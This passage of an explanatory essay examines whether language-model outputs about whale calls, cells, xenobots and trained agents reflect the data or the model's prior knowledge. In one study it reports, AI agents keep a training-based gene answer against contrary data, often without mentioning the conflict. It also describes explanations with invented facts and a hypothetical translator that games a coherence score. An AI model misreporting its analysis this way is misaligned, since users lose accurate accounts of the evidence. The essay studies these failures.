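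The inventions were no longer coherent when the models translated one paragraph at a time. GPT-3.5 produced passages about forest fires, a revolt against the British, injustice, a council of elders, a thirsty crow and a tiger, which make little sense in any order. GPT-5 kept to the railway throughout, and most of its account matches the English article. But it also described a railway minister building two roads because of "the Naga movement", which appears neither in the English article nor in GPT-5's own translation of the whole text. The dates around that passage were still in the right order, so a good shuffle score doesn't show that every sentence is correct.

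A more serious loophole is that a translator could score well by using only each call's position in the exchange. Paradise and colleagues concede that if segments began with rising numbers, a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers. They reply that anyone reading the output would notice. That is true of numbers, but other clues to position are harder to spot. A translator could turn the opening call of every exchange into "Hello, everyone", the last into "Goodbye, see you at the surface", and anything in between into "The squid are deep tonight". With three calls, the true order would beat all five alternatives almost every time. The remark about squid would still be invented, but readers would have no reason to suspect it, because real conversations also begin with greetings and end with farewells.

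Animal recordings could easily contain such clues. A boat gets louder as it approaches, and a microphone on a diving whale picks up different background noise at different depths. The overlapping windows in the MEG experiments similarly revealed word lengths. One control would run the test on the background sound between calls, where any score above 0.5 would indicate a leak. Another would replace the third call in one exchange with the third call from a different exchange. This swap should make a real translation less coherent but hardly change one that relies on position.

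A translator can also get the relationships between calls right while getting their content wrong. If one call regularly prompts another, translating the pair as "Are you hungry?" and "Yes, very" may score as well as translating it as "Is it safe?" and "Yes, quite", though at most one translation is right. In this report's terms, a high score is evidence of dependence, provided that nothing except the calls reveals the order, but it does not establish accuracy.

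### If the signals are not like a language

A perfect translator can also fail the test. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that repeatedly call "I'm here. Where are you?" Shuffling such an exchange changes nothing, so even a flawless translation scores about 0.5. A low score could mean that the translator is bad or that the animals don't build on each other's calls. For simple signals, Paradise and colleagues suggest also checking translations against observations such as location, temperature and feeding.

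Many animals may be closer to the cows than to the argumentative whale calf. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether software could find the structure in primates' calls and gestures, as a grammar program links an adjective to its noun. Random guessing gets on average 2/n of the links right in a sequence of n units. Because chimpanzee sequences are so short, guessing would get more than 79 percent right, compared with 51 percent for geladas, a kind of monkey, and about 13 percent for human sentences.

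Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues optimistically conclude that any decent program must do well on chimpanzees. But the same arithmetic makes a translator's errors harder to detect, because a short sequence contains little that could contradict them. Two calls can be reordered in only one way, and a single call can't be reordered at all.

### Playing calls back to the animals

Biologists have long used playback experiments, a much older method that doesn't require English. They play a recorded call through a loudspeaker and measure how the listening animals respond. They rely on that response instead of the language model's judgement.

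Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published the classic example in 1980. Vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park make different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The team played recorded alarms from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around, and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. Leopard alarms made monkeys on the ground run into trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down. Changing the length or loudness of the calls made little difference, so the monkeys were not simply responding to how frightened the caller sounded.

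More recently, Michael Pardo and colleagues (2024) analysed 469 calls from wild elephants in Kenya to test whether elephants use something like names. Their statistical model correctly identified a call's intended recipient 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent in a control analysis. They then played 17 elephants two calls each from the same caller, one originally meant for that elephant and one meant for another. The elephants approached the loudspeaker faster and called back sooner when the call had been meant for them. Since the caller was the same both times, a familiar voice can't explain the difference. This playback result is convincing without the model's guesses, which were mostly wrong.

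Playback experiments still don't translate a call. A monkey that runs up a tree might have heard the equivalent of "leopard", "climb" or "danger on the ground", and it would behave much the same in each case. But the listener's behaviour does narrow the possible meanings, which a language model can't do by choosing the likeliest sentence.

Pilcher describes a current attempt by Laela Sayigh's team to interpret the whistles of wild bottlenose dolphins in Florida. The team has catalogued more than 250 *signature whistles*, which individual dolphins use to identify themselves. About half of the whistles from free-swimming dolphins are of other kinds, and the team has found 20 kinds that several dolphins share. It now plays these underwater while drones film the dolphins' response. In 2025 the team tentatively linked one to alarm and another to surprise.

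Paradise and colleagues would rather avoid playback, partly for ethical reasons. Sperm whales that heard killer whale calls broke off their dives and gathered together, and song sparrows exposed to predator sounds for a long time produced 40 percent fewer young. Predator sounds are among the harshest anyone could play, and a call from a companion should be less disturbing. Still, repeated friendly calls temporarily changed how groups of marmosets behaved.

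The other part is about cost. Suppose observing one exchange costs a fraction ε of one playback experiment. Paradise and colleagues prove that with a quarter of the budget for n playback experiments, a translator learned from observation alone is very likely to be worse by at most

√(ε(6 + 40/n))

on a scale from 0 to 1, if each experiment teaches no more than one bit about the right translator. When observation is 2,400 times cheaper and n is large, the gap is about 0.05. They conclude that playback isn't worth the price while even rough translation is out of reach, though it may become useful for fine distinctions later.

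The proof is sound, but the scale measures how well translations fit the available observations, or how well they do on the shuffle test, not whether they are true. If fiction can do well on that scale, the theorem doesn't protect against it, but a few playbacks would. If a translator renders one coda as "let's dive" and another as "stay here", researchers could write down the prediction, play both codas and count the dives.

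### The critics

In 2023 Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi, biologists at Tel Aviv University, set out what AI would have to achieve before anyone could claim to talk with animals like Doctor Dolittle, the fictional vet. Their conditions are:

- It must use the animal's own signals, not ones that people have taught it.
- It must work in several contexts, not only courtship or alarm, for example.
- The animal must respond measurably, as if to a member of its own species.

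The talking buttons that some dog owners use don't test the dogs' own signals, because the buttons play human words. Pilcher reports a study by Federico Rossano in which many dogs reacted appropriately to the words whether their owner or a stranger pressed the button. Including strangers was a sensible precaution against another Clever Hans. The vervet experiment used the animals' own signals and observed their response, but it covered only alarm calls. NatureLM-audio and the shuffle test don't involve a response from any animal.

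CETI's researchers could fairly answer that these are conditions for conversation. A translator that only listened might be accurate without meeting them. Several experts on animal communication don't want a conversation anyway. In *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, the dolphin researcher Stephanie King calls the focus on speaking dolphin a disservice to the animals. She wants to understand their communication on its own terms, partly because dolphins process sound differently from humans. Joyce Poole, one of Pardo's co-authors on the elephant study, finds the idea of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". Neither objection rules out AI as a tool, and King says it can transform research when people use it responsibly.

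Luke Rendell, who studies marine mammals at the University of St Andrews, told the newspaper that some organisations treat decoding as a matter of "when", not "if", and that similar overreach has damaged the field before. The theory supports his first point, because it says decoding can succeed only if an animal's communication is complex enough, and nobody has yet established that for any animal.

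The argument over whale "vowels" shows how a description can suggest more than the data support. Gašper Beguš, a linguist with CETI, and his colleagues found that the clicks in some codas have one strong band of frequencies and those in others have two, and compared these patterns to the vowels *a* and *i*. A sceptic can point out that a sperm whale's click consists of several pulses from inside its head, which a microphone may pick up differently depending on its angle to the whale. *Music of the Deep* (2026) cites earlier work on this effect in coda clicks.

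Beguš's team can reasonably reply that its recordings came from tags attached to the whales, which keep the microphone in a more stable position. According to *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda*, later work also found that the vowel-like patterns interact with the type of coda. If the recording angle produced these patterns, there would be no obvious reason for them to vary with the rhythm of the clicks, unless whales tend to hold different postures for different codas.

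But even if whales control these patterns deliberately, the word "vowel" describes only the sound. English vowels distinguish "bat" from "bit" without meaning anything themselves. Researchers could test whether the difference matters to whales by playing them two codas with the same timing but different "vowels" and comparing their responses.

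## Who understands the instruction when people talk to cells through a language model?

Biologists can check statements about cells far more easily than statements about whale codas. They can measure which genes a cell is using, give it a drug or an electric current, and observe how it responds. Since 2025, researchers have used language models both to describe cells in English and to steer them with typed instructions. The cells supply real information or behaviour, but so far only the software has had to understand English.

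### Turning a cell into a sentence

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different ones. A cell that is using a gene makes RNA copies of it, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies. The result is thousands of numbers for each cell, which are hard to interpret without special tools.

Google and Yale University built a family of language models, Cell2Sentence-Scale or C2S-Scale, that receives this information as text. David van Dijk and Bryan Perozzi (2025), in *Teaching machines the language of biology*, describe how it works:

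1. Measure how active each gene in the cell is.
2. Sort the genes from most to least active.
3. Write out the names of the most active genes in that order, without the numbers. The developers call this list a "cell sentence".
4. Give the list to the language model with a question, such as whether the cell is cancerous.

The models are versions of Gemma, Google's general-purpose language model, trained further on more than a billion word fragments of cell data, experimental notes and scientific papers. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach as an improvement on earlier cell models, which had difficulty using written information.

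Google's *Our new C2S-Scale LLM helps researchers have conversations with cells* invites readers to imagine asking a cell how it is feeling. Standard sequencing methods break a cell open to collect its RNA, so the cell is already dead when a researcher questions the model. The model answers every question, including follow-ups, from the same list of the cell's genes, ranked by their expression at a single moment.

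Suppose the list begins with INS and IAPP, two genes that are very active in the beta cells of the pancreas. The model's output might be that this is a beta cell, which releases insulin when blood sugar rises. The order of the names came from the cell, but the link between those names and beta cells came from the model's training, as did the statement about blood sugar, which nobody measured. Van Dijk and Perozzi acknowledge that answers draw on both the cell data and the biology the models learned beforehand.

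Training also rewarded the models for answers close in meaning to a reference answer. That should improve accuracy, but a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model used the gene list or guessed from the question.

### A drug prediction that worked

C2S-Scale's most impressive result is a prediction about cancer treatment. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, which lets the immune system recognise diseased cells. Many tumours display too few fragments for the immune system to notice. Interferon, an immune signalling protein, can increase the display, but only modestly at a low dose. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would increase the display only where some interferon was already present.

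The team used the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, first with data from patient samples with weak interferon signals and then with data from isolated cells with no immune surroundings. For silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, the model predicted a strong increase in the patient samples and little or none in the isolated cells.

The researchers then tested silmitasertib on living human neuroendocrine cells, a type missing from the model's training data. The drug had no effect alone, but together with low-dose interferon it increased the display by roughly 50 percent.

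This prediction was specific and could easily have failed, so it is good evidence of accuracy but weaker evidence that the answer came from the cells. The model received a description of each treatment in words, so any information it used about silmitasertib came from its training. Biologists already knew that CK2 affects the immune system, although Azizi and Perozzi say that nobody had reported this effect of silmitasertib. Between 10 and 30 percent of the drugs the model picked out were already known from earlier research. A model that combined scattered facts from the literature would still be useful, but its answers would reflect the literature more than the cells.

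The difference between the two settings could have come from the gene lists. Swapping the lists between the settings would test this, but Azizi and Perozzi don't report doing so. They also give laboratory results for only one drug, so the model's overall success rate is unknown.

### What happens without the gene names

Two other teams hid gene names from different language models and got results that seem to conflict at first. The names hardly mattered in one study, but in the other the models relied on them so heavily that they often ignored the data.

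In *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Palayew, Wang and Bader (2025) used Ember-V1, a model that converts text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They gave it gene lists from cells in the aorta, the body's main artery, identified each cell's type from the ten most similar cells of known type, and then altered the lists.

| Change to the gene lists | Cells identified correctly |
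|---|---|
| None | 90.6% |
| Each gene name replaced by its own meaningless code | 83.0% |
| Order shuffled among the genes the model reads | 85.6% |
| Both of these changes | 61.5% |
| Order shuffled across the whole list | 33.4% |
| A new random code every time a gene appears | 31.1% |

With one fixed code per gene, Ember-V1 could no longer use anything it had learned about INS or insulin. But two beta cells would still have the same codes near the top of their lists, so the model could still match them. The last two changes destroyed that resemblance. Ember-V1 reads only about the first 152 names on average, and shuffling the whole list fills those places with random genes.

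Most of the accuracy therefore came from patterns in the cells, but the names mattered more for rare cell types. Hiding the names lowered the result from 0.84 to 0.61 on a score that gives every cell type equal weight.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studied AI agents that analyse a dataset and answer multiple-choice questions about it. On 18 questions, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models were right 95 percent of the time with the data and 83 percent without it. For ten questions about particular genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the questions and the data with a code. They also made versions of the data that supported a different answer.

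| Result on the ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the evidence when it was reversed | 58% | 93% |

The agents could still answer the questions from the data when the names were hidden, so they had been able to do the analysis all along. Their prior knowledge had apparently interfered when the names were visible.

In one test, agents had to name the gene that identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human hamstring tendon. The right answer was PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other agents also chose it, making PECAM1 the answer in all 16 runs, though in three runs the agent also reported that the data couldn't settle the question. When the researchers instead swapped the measurements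 of PECAM1 with those of PAX7, a muscle gene, the agents still chose PECAM1 in 11 of the 16 runs.

This works like the test in which the typist saw a key and the helper saw a cup. The data pointed to PAX7, the model's training pointed to PECAM1, and the answer usually matched the training. That answer was right for real tendons, and a biologist might also distrust such strange data. But across all the questions, in most runs where the agents kept the answer from training, they never mentioned that the data conflicted with it.

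The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. Palayew and colleagues gave their model labelled cells for comparison, so it needed little knowledge of biology. Zhang and Li asked about genes with well-known roles, and a model can answer such questions from memory. C2S-Scale needs a lot of outside knowledge to predict how a cell will respond to a drug, so the same controls would be especially useful there.

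### Moving simulated cells with a sentence

Researchers at the University of Vermont and Tufts University have worked in the other direction, from English to cells. They began with a computer simulation, which Le, Erikson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice*. The simulated cells were 100 discs in a square arena, and each instruction was a single word, such as "cluster".

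A language model called BERT turned the word into 768 numbers. A small neural network then turned those numbers into a force field, a grid of arrows that pushed the discs around. After 500 steps, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, received a graph of the average distance between discs and a picture of their final positions, and had to answer "clustering" or "scattering". A program made random changes to the small network and kept the versions whose results matched the instruction more often.

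In *ZapGPT*, Le, Erickson and colleagues (2025) extended this to whole sentences. They trained the network on only one, "form a cluster", and used a different vision-language model to score the final picture from 0 to 1. The discs never received the sentence. They responded only to the arrows and to one another, moving apart when they got too close.

The team then tried eight new instructions, including "assemble the cells" and "scatter apart", and all eight received average scores well above 0.5. The researchers also checked the results with a measure that the network's training had not used, the average distance between the discs at the start and the end. The discs moved closer together for all four clustering instructions and further apart for three of the four scattering ones.

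"Drift apart from one another" was the exception. The vision-language model gave the results an average score of 0.93, and only the distance measure revealed that the discs had not spread out significantly. The model gave only 0.69 for "scatter apart", which did spread them. The scoring question included the original instruction, which may have biased the model towards finding what the instruction described.

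The network was trained only to form clusters, and its ability to scatter discs probably comes largely from the part that turns sentences into numbers. Le and colleagues had replaced BERT, which gave "cluster" and "scatter" very similar numbers, with a model that gives them clearly different ones. A sentence whose numbers are far from those of "form a cluster" then produces a different force field, and many force fields would push discs towards the walls. The test needs a meaningless instruction as a control. If "purple Tuesday" also scattered the discs, the network would have learned only to recognise requests for a cluster.

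At the end of *ZapGPT*, Le and colleagues suggest that cells or tissues might one day use language models to signal their needs, which would give them "a kind of 'voice'". They also imagine cells learning to persuade people to help them recover. The simulation offers no evidence for this, because a language model received information about the discs only as a picture to score. A tissue with such a voice would raise the same question as the talking houseplant, whose worry about its roots came from the language model.

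### One electric pulse and 155 xenobots

In October 2026 the group moved on to living cells. Xenobots are small clumps of frog cells that assemble themselves and swim, although they have no nervous system. Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, analysed 155 old recordings, each of a different xenobot, and did no new experiments. The camera filmed each bot before and after experimenters sent one electric pulse through the dish. The current was always 20 milliamps, but the pulse length varied from 1 to 327 seconds.

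The team ignored everything that happened during the pulse, when the current itself could move the bot or produce bubbles. Before the pulse, 121 bots were moving. None of the 22 that received 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes, while 17 of the 19 that received more than 220 seconds did. In between, the proportion that stopped rose steadily with pulse length.

The table gives the chance of each behaviour that the researchers estimated for three pulse lengths.

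| Behaviour after the pulse | Bots that did it | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 240 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 10 minutes | 61 of 121 | 2% | 35% | 76% |
| Moves faster than before | 21 of 121 | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Slows but keeps moving | 37 of 121 | 64% | 33% | 20% |
| Stops, then moves again | 36 of 81 | 83% | 56% | 38% |
| Starts moving from rest | 10 of 34 | 62% | 36% | 24% |
| Reverses its turning direction | 10 of 59 | 16% | 17% | 17% |

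Le and colleagues conclude that the length of the pulse can make a bot stop, keep moving or speed up. They also conclude that it does not set the turning direction or make a still bot start moving, and that it affects restarting weakly if at all. The evidence on turning is clear, since about 17 percent of bots reversed direction at every pulse length. The conclusion about still bots is less secure, because the estimates for them fall from 62 to 24 percent as the pulse gets longer, though with only 34 bots this could easily be chance.

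The archive also has no *sham controls*, recordings in which experimenters do everything except send the pulse. The team tried to create some by marking false pulses in footage recorded before the real ones. A sound statistical test should find an effect of a false pulse about 5 percent of the time. One kind of test found a rise in 21 to 23 percent of cases and a fall about as often, because bots change their behaviour over tens of minutes anyway. The researchers rightly abandoned the idea. They can show that longer pulses are associated with more stopping, but not how a bot would have behaved without a pulse, so a one-second pulse may have had no effect on a bot that keeps swimming after it.

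### A judge that never saw the pulse

To connect the recordings with English, the team needed to know how well each bot's behaviour matched each instruction. They wrote 176 instructions, from "Bring the creature to a stop" to impossible ones such as "make it photosynthesise", and used Claude Opus 5.5 as a critic. For each bot, a fresh session received plots of its movement before and after the pulse. The model first described what the bot did and then scored every instruction from 0 to 100. Neither the plots nor the prompt revealed the length of the pulse or the researchers' own measurements.

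One bot swam steadily before the pulse and hardly moved afterwards. The critic scored it 85 for "Bring the creature to a stop" and 5 for "Let it keep exploring the dish".

Le and colleagues compared the scores with their measurements using a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC). For an instruction to stop, the AUC is the probability that the critic gave a randomly chosen bot that stopped a higher score than a randomly chosen bot that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect critic gets 1.

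The first set of plots showed each bot's speed and path for 15 minutes after the pulse. The critic's AUC was 0.95 for stopping, 0.96 for continuing to move and 0.95 for speeding up. It was only 0.42 for reversing the turning direction, slightly worse than guessing. The team then added a plot of how the bot was turning, put arrows on the path and included the rest of the recording. The AUC for reversing the turning direction rose to 0.92.

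That failure is reassuring. The critic could have written a fluent account of a bot's turning from the first plots, but its scores were no use until the plots showed the turning. Its success therefore depended on information from the bot. (Only 10 bots reversed direction, so both figures are rough.)

The critic also exposed a mistake in the researchers' definitions. One bot paused for about two minutes after the pulse and then swam as fast as before. It counted as stopped under those definitions because its average speed over one three-minute period was so low. The critic gave it only 15 to 20 out of 100 for "freeze" and described a pause followed by fast swimming, which was more accurate.

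These results show that a language model can read a graph of a xenobot's movements and match it to an English sentence. The researchers used one model and scored each set of plots once, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary between attempts. The critic also gave nearly identical scores to different wordings of the same request.

### Where "do not stop" is understood

The last part of the system turns a new instruction into a pulse. A *sentence encoder*, a language model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, processes the instruction. A small neural network converts that list into just two numbers, β₀ and β₁, which give the chance of the requested behaviour for any pulse length:

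P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁z))

Here z is the length of the pulse on a logarithmic scale. If β₁ is positive, longer pulses make the behaviour more likely, and if it is negative, shorter ones do. The curve always rises or falls, so the best choice is always either the longest pulse available (330 seconds) or the shortest (1 second).

The team trained the small network on 114 of the instructions, using the critic's scores, and tested it on others. For the three behaviours that the pulse can set, the network chose the correct end of the range for all 26 new instructions, including ten with negations, such as "never let it come to rest". Eight of those ten were requests for continued or faster movement, so a system that always chose the short pulse would get eight right. But that system would fail every plain instruction to stop, so the full score on all 26 is more convincing than the result on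 the negations alone.

Changing the encoder shows that it is the part that handles negation. The successful encoder had been trained on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. This training teaches an encoder to distinguish "stop" from "do not stop". With an encoder that lacked it, the system got only 17 or 18 of the 26 instructions right, and 5 of the 10 negations, on the same recordings of the bots. Giving the team's system more adjustable parts didn't help, and Le and colleagues conclude that the encoder's numbers already contained the information needed for new wordings.

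The understanding of "do not stop" is in the sentence encoder, which learned it from human sentences. The critic also has to understand the instructions to score them, but it is used only during training. The xenobot would receive one second of current for either "do not stop" or "go faster", so nothing in the dish could distinguish the two requests. At most one bit of information from the sentence reaches the xenobot, which is the choice between a long and a short current.

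The xenobots contribute something essential, because their behaviour determines which pulse goes with which request. If long pulses had made them swim and short ones had stopped them, the network would have learned the opposite rule. But a toy boat with a slow fuse that cuts the motor after a long pulse could play the same part. After training on recordings of the boat, the system could carry out "do not stop" just as well.

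The researchers compared the chosen pulses with old recordings kept out of training. Nobody has yet typed an instruction and watched a living bot carry it out. The researchers also describe a version that would refuse a request when no pulse in the range makes the behaviour likely enough, but testing it would require new experiments.

### What cells can do without any language

None of this shows that cells are unintelligent, because a single pulse gives them little chance to show what they can do. Experiments without a translator provide better evidence.

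In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin of Tufts University caused facial defects in frog embryos and tracked the tadpoles as they grew. Over the first few months, the misshapen and misplaced jaws and gill arches became largely normal, moving along different paths from those in healthy tadpoles. If each part followed a fixed route, a jaw that started in the wrong place would finish in the wrong place, so the growing tissue must have responded in some way to where its parts were. The team suggested that facial structures measure their position relative to nearby organs and adjust it.

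The tadpole study meets the standard for competence much better than the xenobot study does. The tadpoles corrected an arrangement that normal development would not have prepared them for, and nobody chose the movements or put the result into words.

Levin, an author of all three studies that steer cells with language, considers this a form of intelligence. In Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he defines intelligence as the capacity to reach goals despite obstacles and new circumstances, as estimated by an observer. A tissue can show it by reaching the right anatomy from the wrong starting point. He uses the word *bioprompting* for simple signals that set off complex abilities in the cells that receive them. Wasp embryos do this when they signal a leaf to build a gall, a structure unlike anything the plant normally grows. Levin also reports that the right electrical signal can make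 almost any tissue in a frog embryo, even in the gut or tail, form an eye. The signal contains almost none of the instructions for building an eye, so the cells must supply the rest.

The xenobot pulse is a much less impressive prompt. Le and colleagues looked for movements after the pulse that were unlike any that other bots made before it. They found them in 0.7 percent of the segments they examined, less than the 1 percent expected by chance. The pulse changed how much the bots moved, but it didn't bring out a hidden ability.

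A sceptic can accept all the tadpole results and still object to the word "intelligence". In a 2018 paper about bacteria and plants, the philosopher Fred Adams argued that cognition takes more than responding to information. It needs states that represent the world and can be mistaken about it. On this view, a tadpole's face might repair itself through chemical and mechanical feedback, with no more thought than a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from many starting points.

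Levin accepts a version of the comparison. He writes that even a bowling ball rolling downhill has a goal, though an extremely small one, and that tissues are much further along the same scale. He uses such language for a practical reason, arguing that researchers who ask what a tissue is trying to achieve will discover treatments they would miss by studying only its molecules.

That is a reasonable test, but the tadpole experiment alone can't settle the question, because the face would be expected to recover whether a feedback mechanism or a goal guided the repair. Researchers could learn more by displacing the neighbouring organs as well as the jaw. If the jaw then settled in the wrong place but at the usual distance from its neighbours, simple local measurements would explain the repair. If the whole face still came out right, the repair would have to depend on more than these local distances.

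## Do explanations of a trained agent describe the agent or the sensible thing to do?

Researchers sometimes write a computer agent's rules themselves, so they can check an explanation of the agent against those rules. They can't do this for the repair of a tadpole's face, because nobody can look up what goal, if any, guides it.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network that people can't read directly, so researchers have begun using language models to explain these agents in plain English.

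A language model can often explain a competent agent's actions without watching it. If an agent playing a medic in a rescue game moves towards a room where a victim is lying, anyone who has read the rules would guess that it is going there to rescue the victim. Training pushes agents towards actions that suit the task, and language models have learned a lot about which actions suit most tasks. The better the agent, the more often these guesses will be right, even though they don't depend on the agent.

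### An engineer that leaves the rubble alone

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, studied this problem in a simulated search and rescue. An engineer and a medic move around a grid of 20 rooms. The engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic can rescue the victims. The team wrote three strategies for them by hand:

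- *Rescue first*: deal with rubble and victims as soon as they turn up.
- *Explore first*: visit every room before dealing with any rubble or victims.
- *Fixed route*: follow a set path and ignore everything else.

Their method of explaining an agent uses only its observed behaviour:

1. Fit a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain room contains rubble, and each series of answers leads to an action. This is a *surrogate model*, a simple model that copies a system's behaviour so that people can read it.
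2. For the decision that needs explaining, follow the tree from the first question to the action. The answers along the way form the *decision path*.
3. Write the path out in sentences and give it to a language model, along with the action, the rules of the game and three worked examples.

A path through the tree for the explore-first engineer mostly checks whether rooms have been explored, and a path for the rescue-first engineer checks for rubble. The language model can therefore infer from the path what the agent is looking for. The trees chose the same action as the agents 83 to 100 percent of the time, and the system explains a decision only when the tree and the agent choose the same action.

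The team compared this with two baselines. Both received the current situation and the action, and one also received a raw record of what the agent had done in other situations. The other had no record, so its explanations could draw only on the rules, the examples and the single move. A human expert scored GPT-4's explanations, 20 for each combination of strategy, situation and method. In the situations marked "ambiguous", the current move fits both rescue first and explore first, but the next move would differ under the two strategies.

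| Agent's strategy | Situation | What the explanation got right | Decision path | Raw record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | Goal one step away | Exact goal | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Rescue first | Goal further away | Exact goal | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue first | Ambiguous | Strategy | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | Ambiguous | Strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Explore first | Ambiguous | Exact goal | 35% | 0% | 0% |
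| Fixed route | All | Strategy | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without a record of the rescue-first agent's behaviour, GPT-4 still identified its strategy 90 percent of the time and its exact goal 95 percent of the time when the goal was one step away. GPT-4 explained the explore-first agent in the same way, as if it were heading for rubble or victims, and in the ambiguous situations GPT-4 was wrong about the strategy every time. A demonstration limited to the rescue-first agent would therefore have made GPT-4 appear to understand the agent very well.

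We can tell whether an explanation came from an agent's behaviour or from the rules of the game only when the agent does something unexpected. The raw record also shows that a model may not use the data it is given. GPT-4 had evidence of the explore-first strategy in its prompt but did no better in the ambiguous situations than it did with no evidence, much as the agents in Zhang and Li's gene tests kept choosing the familiar gene after the data had changed.

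The decision path did affect the explanation. In one example, the engineer is in the same room and moves east under both strategies. Only the path differs, and the explanation changes with it. The path was less useful for identifying exactly where the agent was going, because it can show that the engineer is looking for unexplored rooms without showing which one it will visit.

The raw record may have failed partly because of how Zhang and colleagues presented it. They wrote the decision path in ordinary sentences, but in the record they described each room as a string of ones and zeros. Only the decision-path prompt included a warning that the agent might not be acting optimally. The worked examples may also have misled GPT-4. The one printed for the explore-first agent explains the agent's move by the rubble, although the same move also led towards unexplored rooms. A human expert wrote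 that example without knowing the agent's strategy and may have made the same assumption as GPT-4.

These differences make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tree itself. They matter less for the baseline with no record, whose prompt was the same for every strategy. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably make better use of the raw record. But without a record, even a much better model could only guess in the ambiguous situations, because it couldn't tell from the rules which strategy the agent follows.

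Another language model, GPT-4o, also ranked explanations in three games and usually put the decision path first. In Pacman, however, it ranked the explanations GPT-4 wrote without a record as the most correct 40 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the decision path. Pacman eats pellets and avoids ghosts, as anyone would expect, so the rules alone explain most of what it does. These rankings are weaker evidence than the expert's scores because they add a second language model's mistakes to those of the first.

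### Readers who could not spot the inventions

Explanations from the decision path contained far fewer invented facts than those from either baseline. The model sometimes invented more when given the raw record than when given no record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that without any behaviour to interpret, the model made fewer assumptions, so it invented fewer facts but also explained less.

They then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high with a decision-path explanation as with a raw-record explanation, the bare path in words or no explanation. Decision-path explanations did not differ significantly from a human expert's, although a study this small could easily miss a difference.

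Participants also had to mark any false information or faulty reasoning. Their marks were not reliably related to the facts the model had invented. Telling people to read an explanation critically therefore protects them poorly against confabulation, even when they can see the agent's movements on the screen.

On average, participants liked raw-record explanations about as much as decision-path ones, although the raw-record explanations helped them much less with prediction. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. They were rewarding explanations for being sensible, and a language model trained on ratings like these will learn to give sensible reasons whether or not they are the agent's.

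### Summarising a whole policy

The agents in the rescue game followed rules that people wrote. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) mostly used agents that had learned their policies, and asked for a summary of each agent's general behaviour instead of a reason for one move. Their program records 50 complete runs of an agent in a small grid world and describes every observation and action in words. GPT-4 Turbo then writes ten summaries from these descriptions, and the program picks one whose meaning is fairly typical of the ten.

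Three of the seven agents had the same task: to find a key and unlock a door. One had learned to do this efficiently, one could see only a small area around itself, and one chose its actions at random. The random agent is the most revealing, because an explanation based on the task would describe it as looking for the key. The summary instead described unstructured behaviour, such as repeatedly opening and closing doors and picking up keys only to drop them, which is good evidence that the summary depended on the recorded runs.

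To check the accuracy of the generated summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own. On average, the generated summaries covered 81 percent of the students' points, and the students accepted 82 percent of the generated points, with partial matches counting as half. These averages exclude the random agent. The other agents avoid lava, steer around obstacles and head for the goal once it comes into view, and a language model could have guessed much of that from the task. Admoni and colleagues don't report a summary written without the recordings, which would have shown how much could be guessed.

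The experts all rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A careful agent might well do this, which is probably where the claim came from.

In a separate study with 192 people, 75.5 percent thought the written summary was better than a video of selected highlights for understanding an agent. One participant praised it because "It describes information that isn't visible in the video." The language model may have taken that information from the 50 recorded runs or made it up, and readers can't tell which. When participants had to use a summary to pick the right agent from three videos, the written summaries gave no significant advantage. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were more confident in their choice but not significantly more accurate.

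### Rewarding explanations that predict

A language model that already knows what an agent did can invent a reason to fit. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, prevent this by hiding the action from their explanation model, which writes its reasoning from only the events that led up to it. Other language models then use that reasoning to estimate how likely each possible action is. During training, the explanation model earns a reward for each sentence that makes the agent's real action seem more likely. Because the estimates are noisy, the team trains another network to smooth them out.

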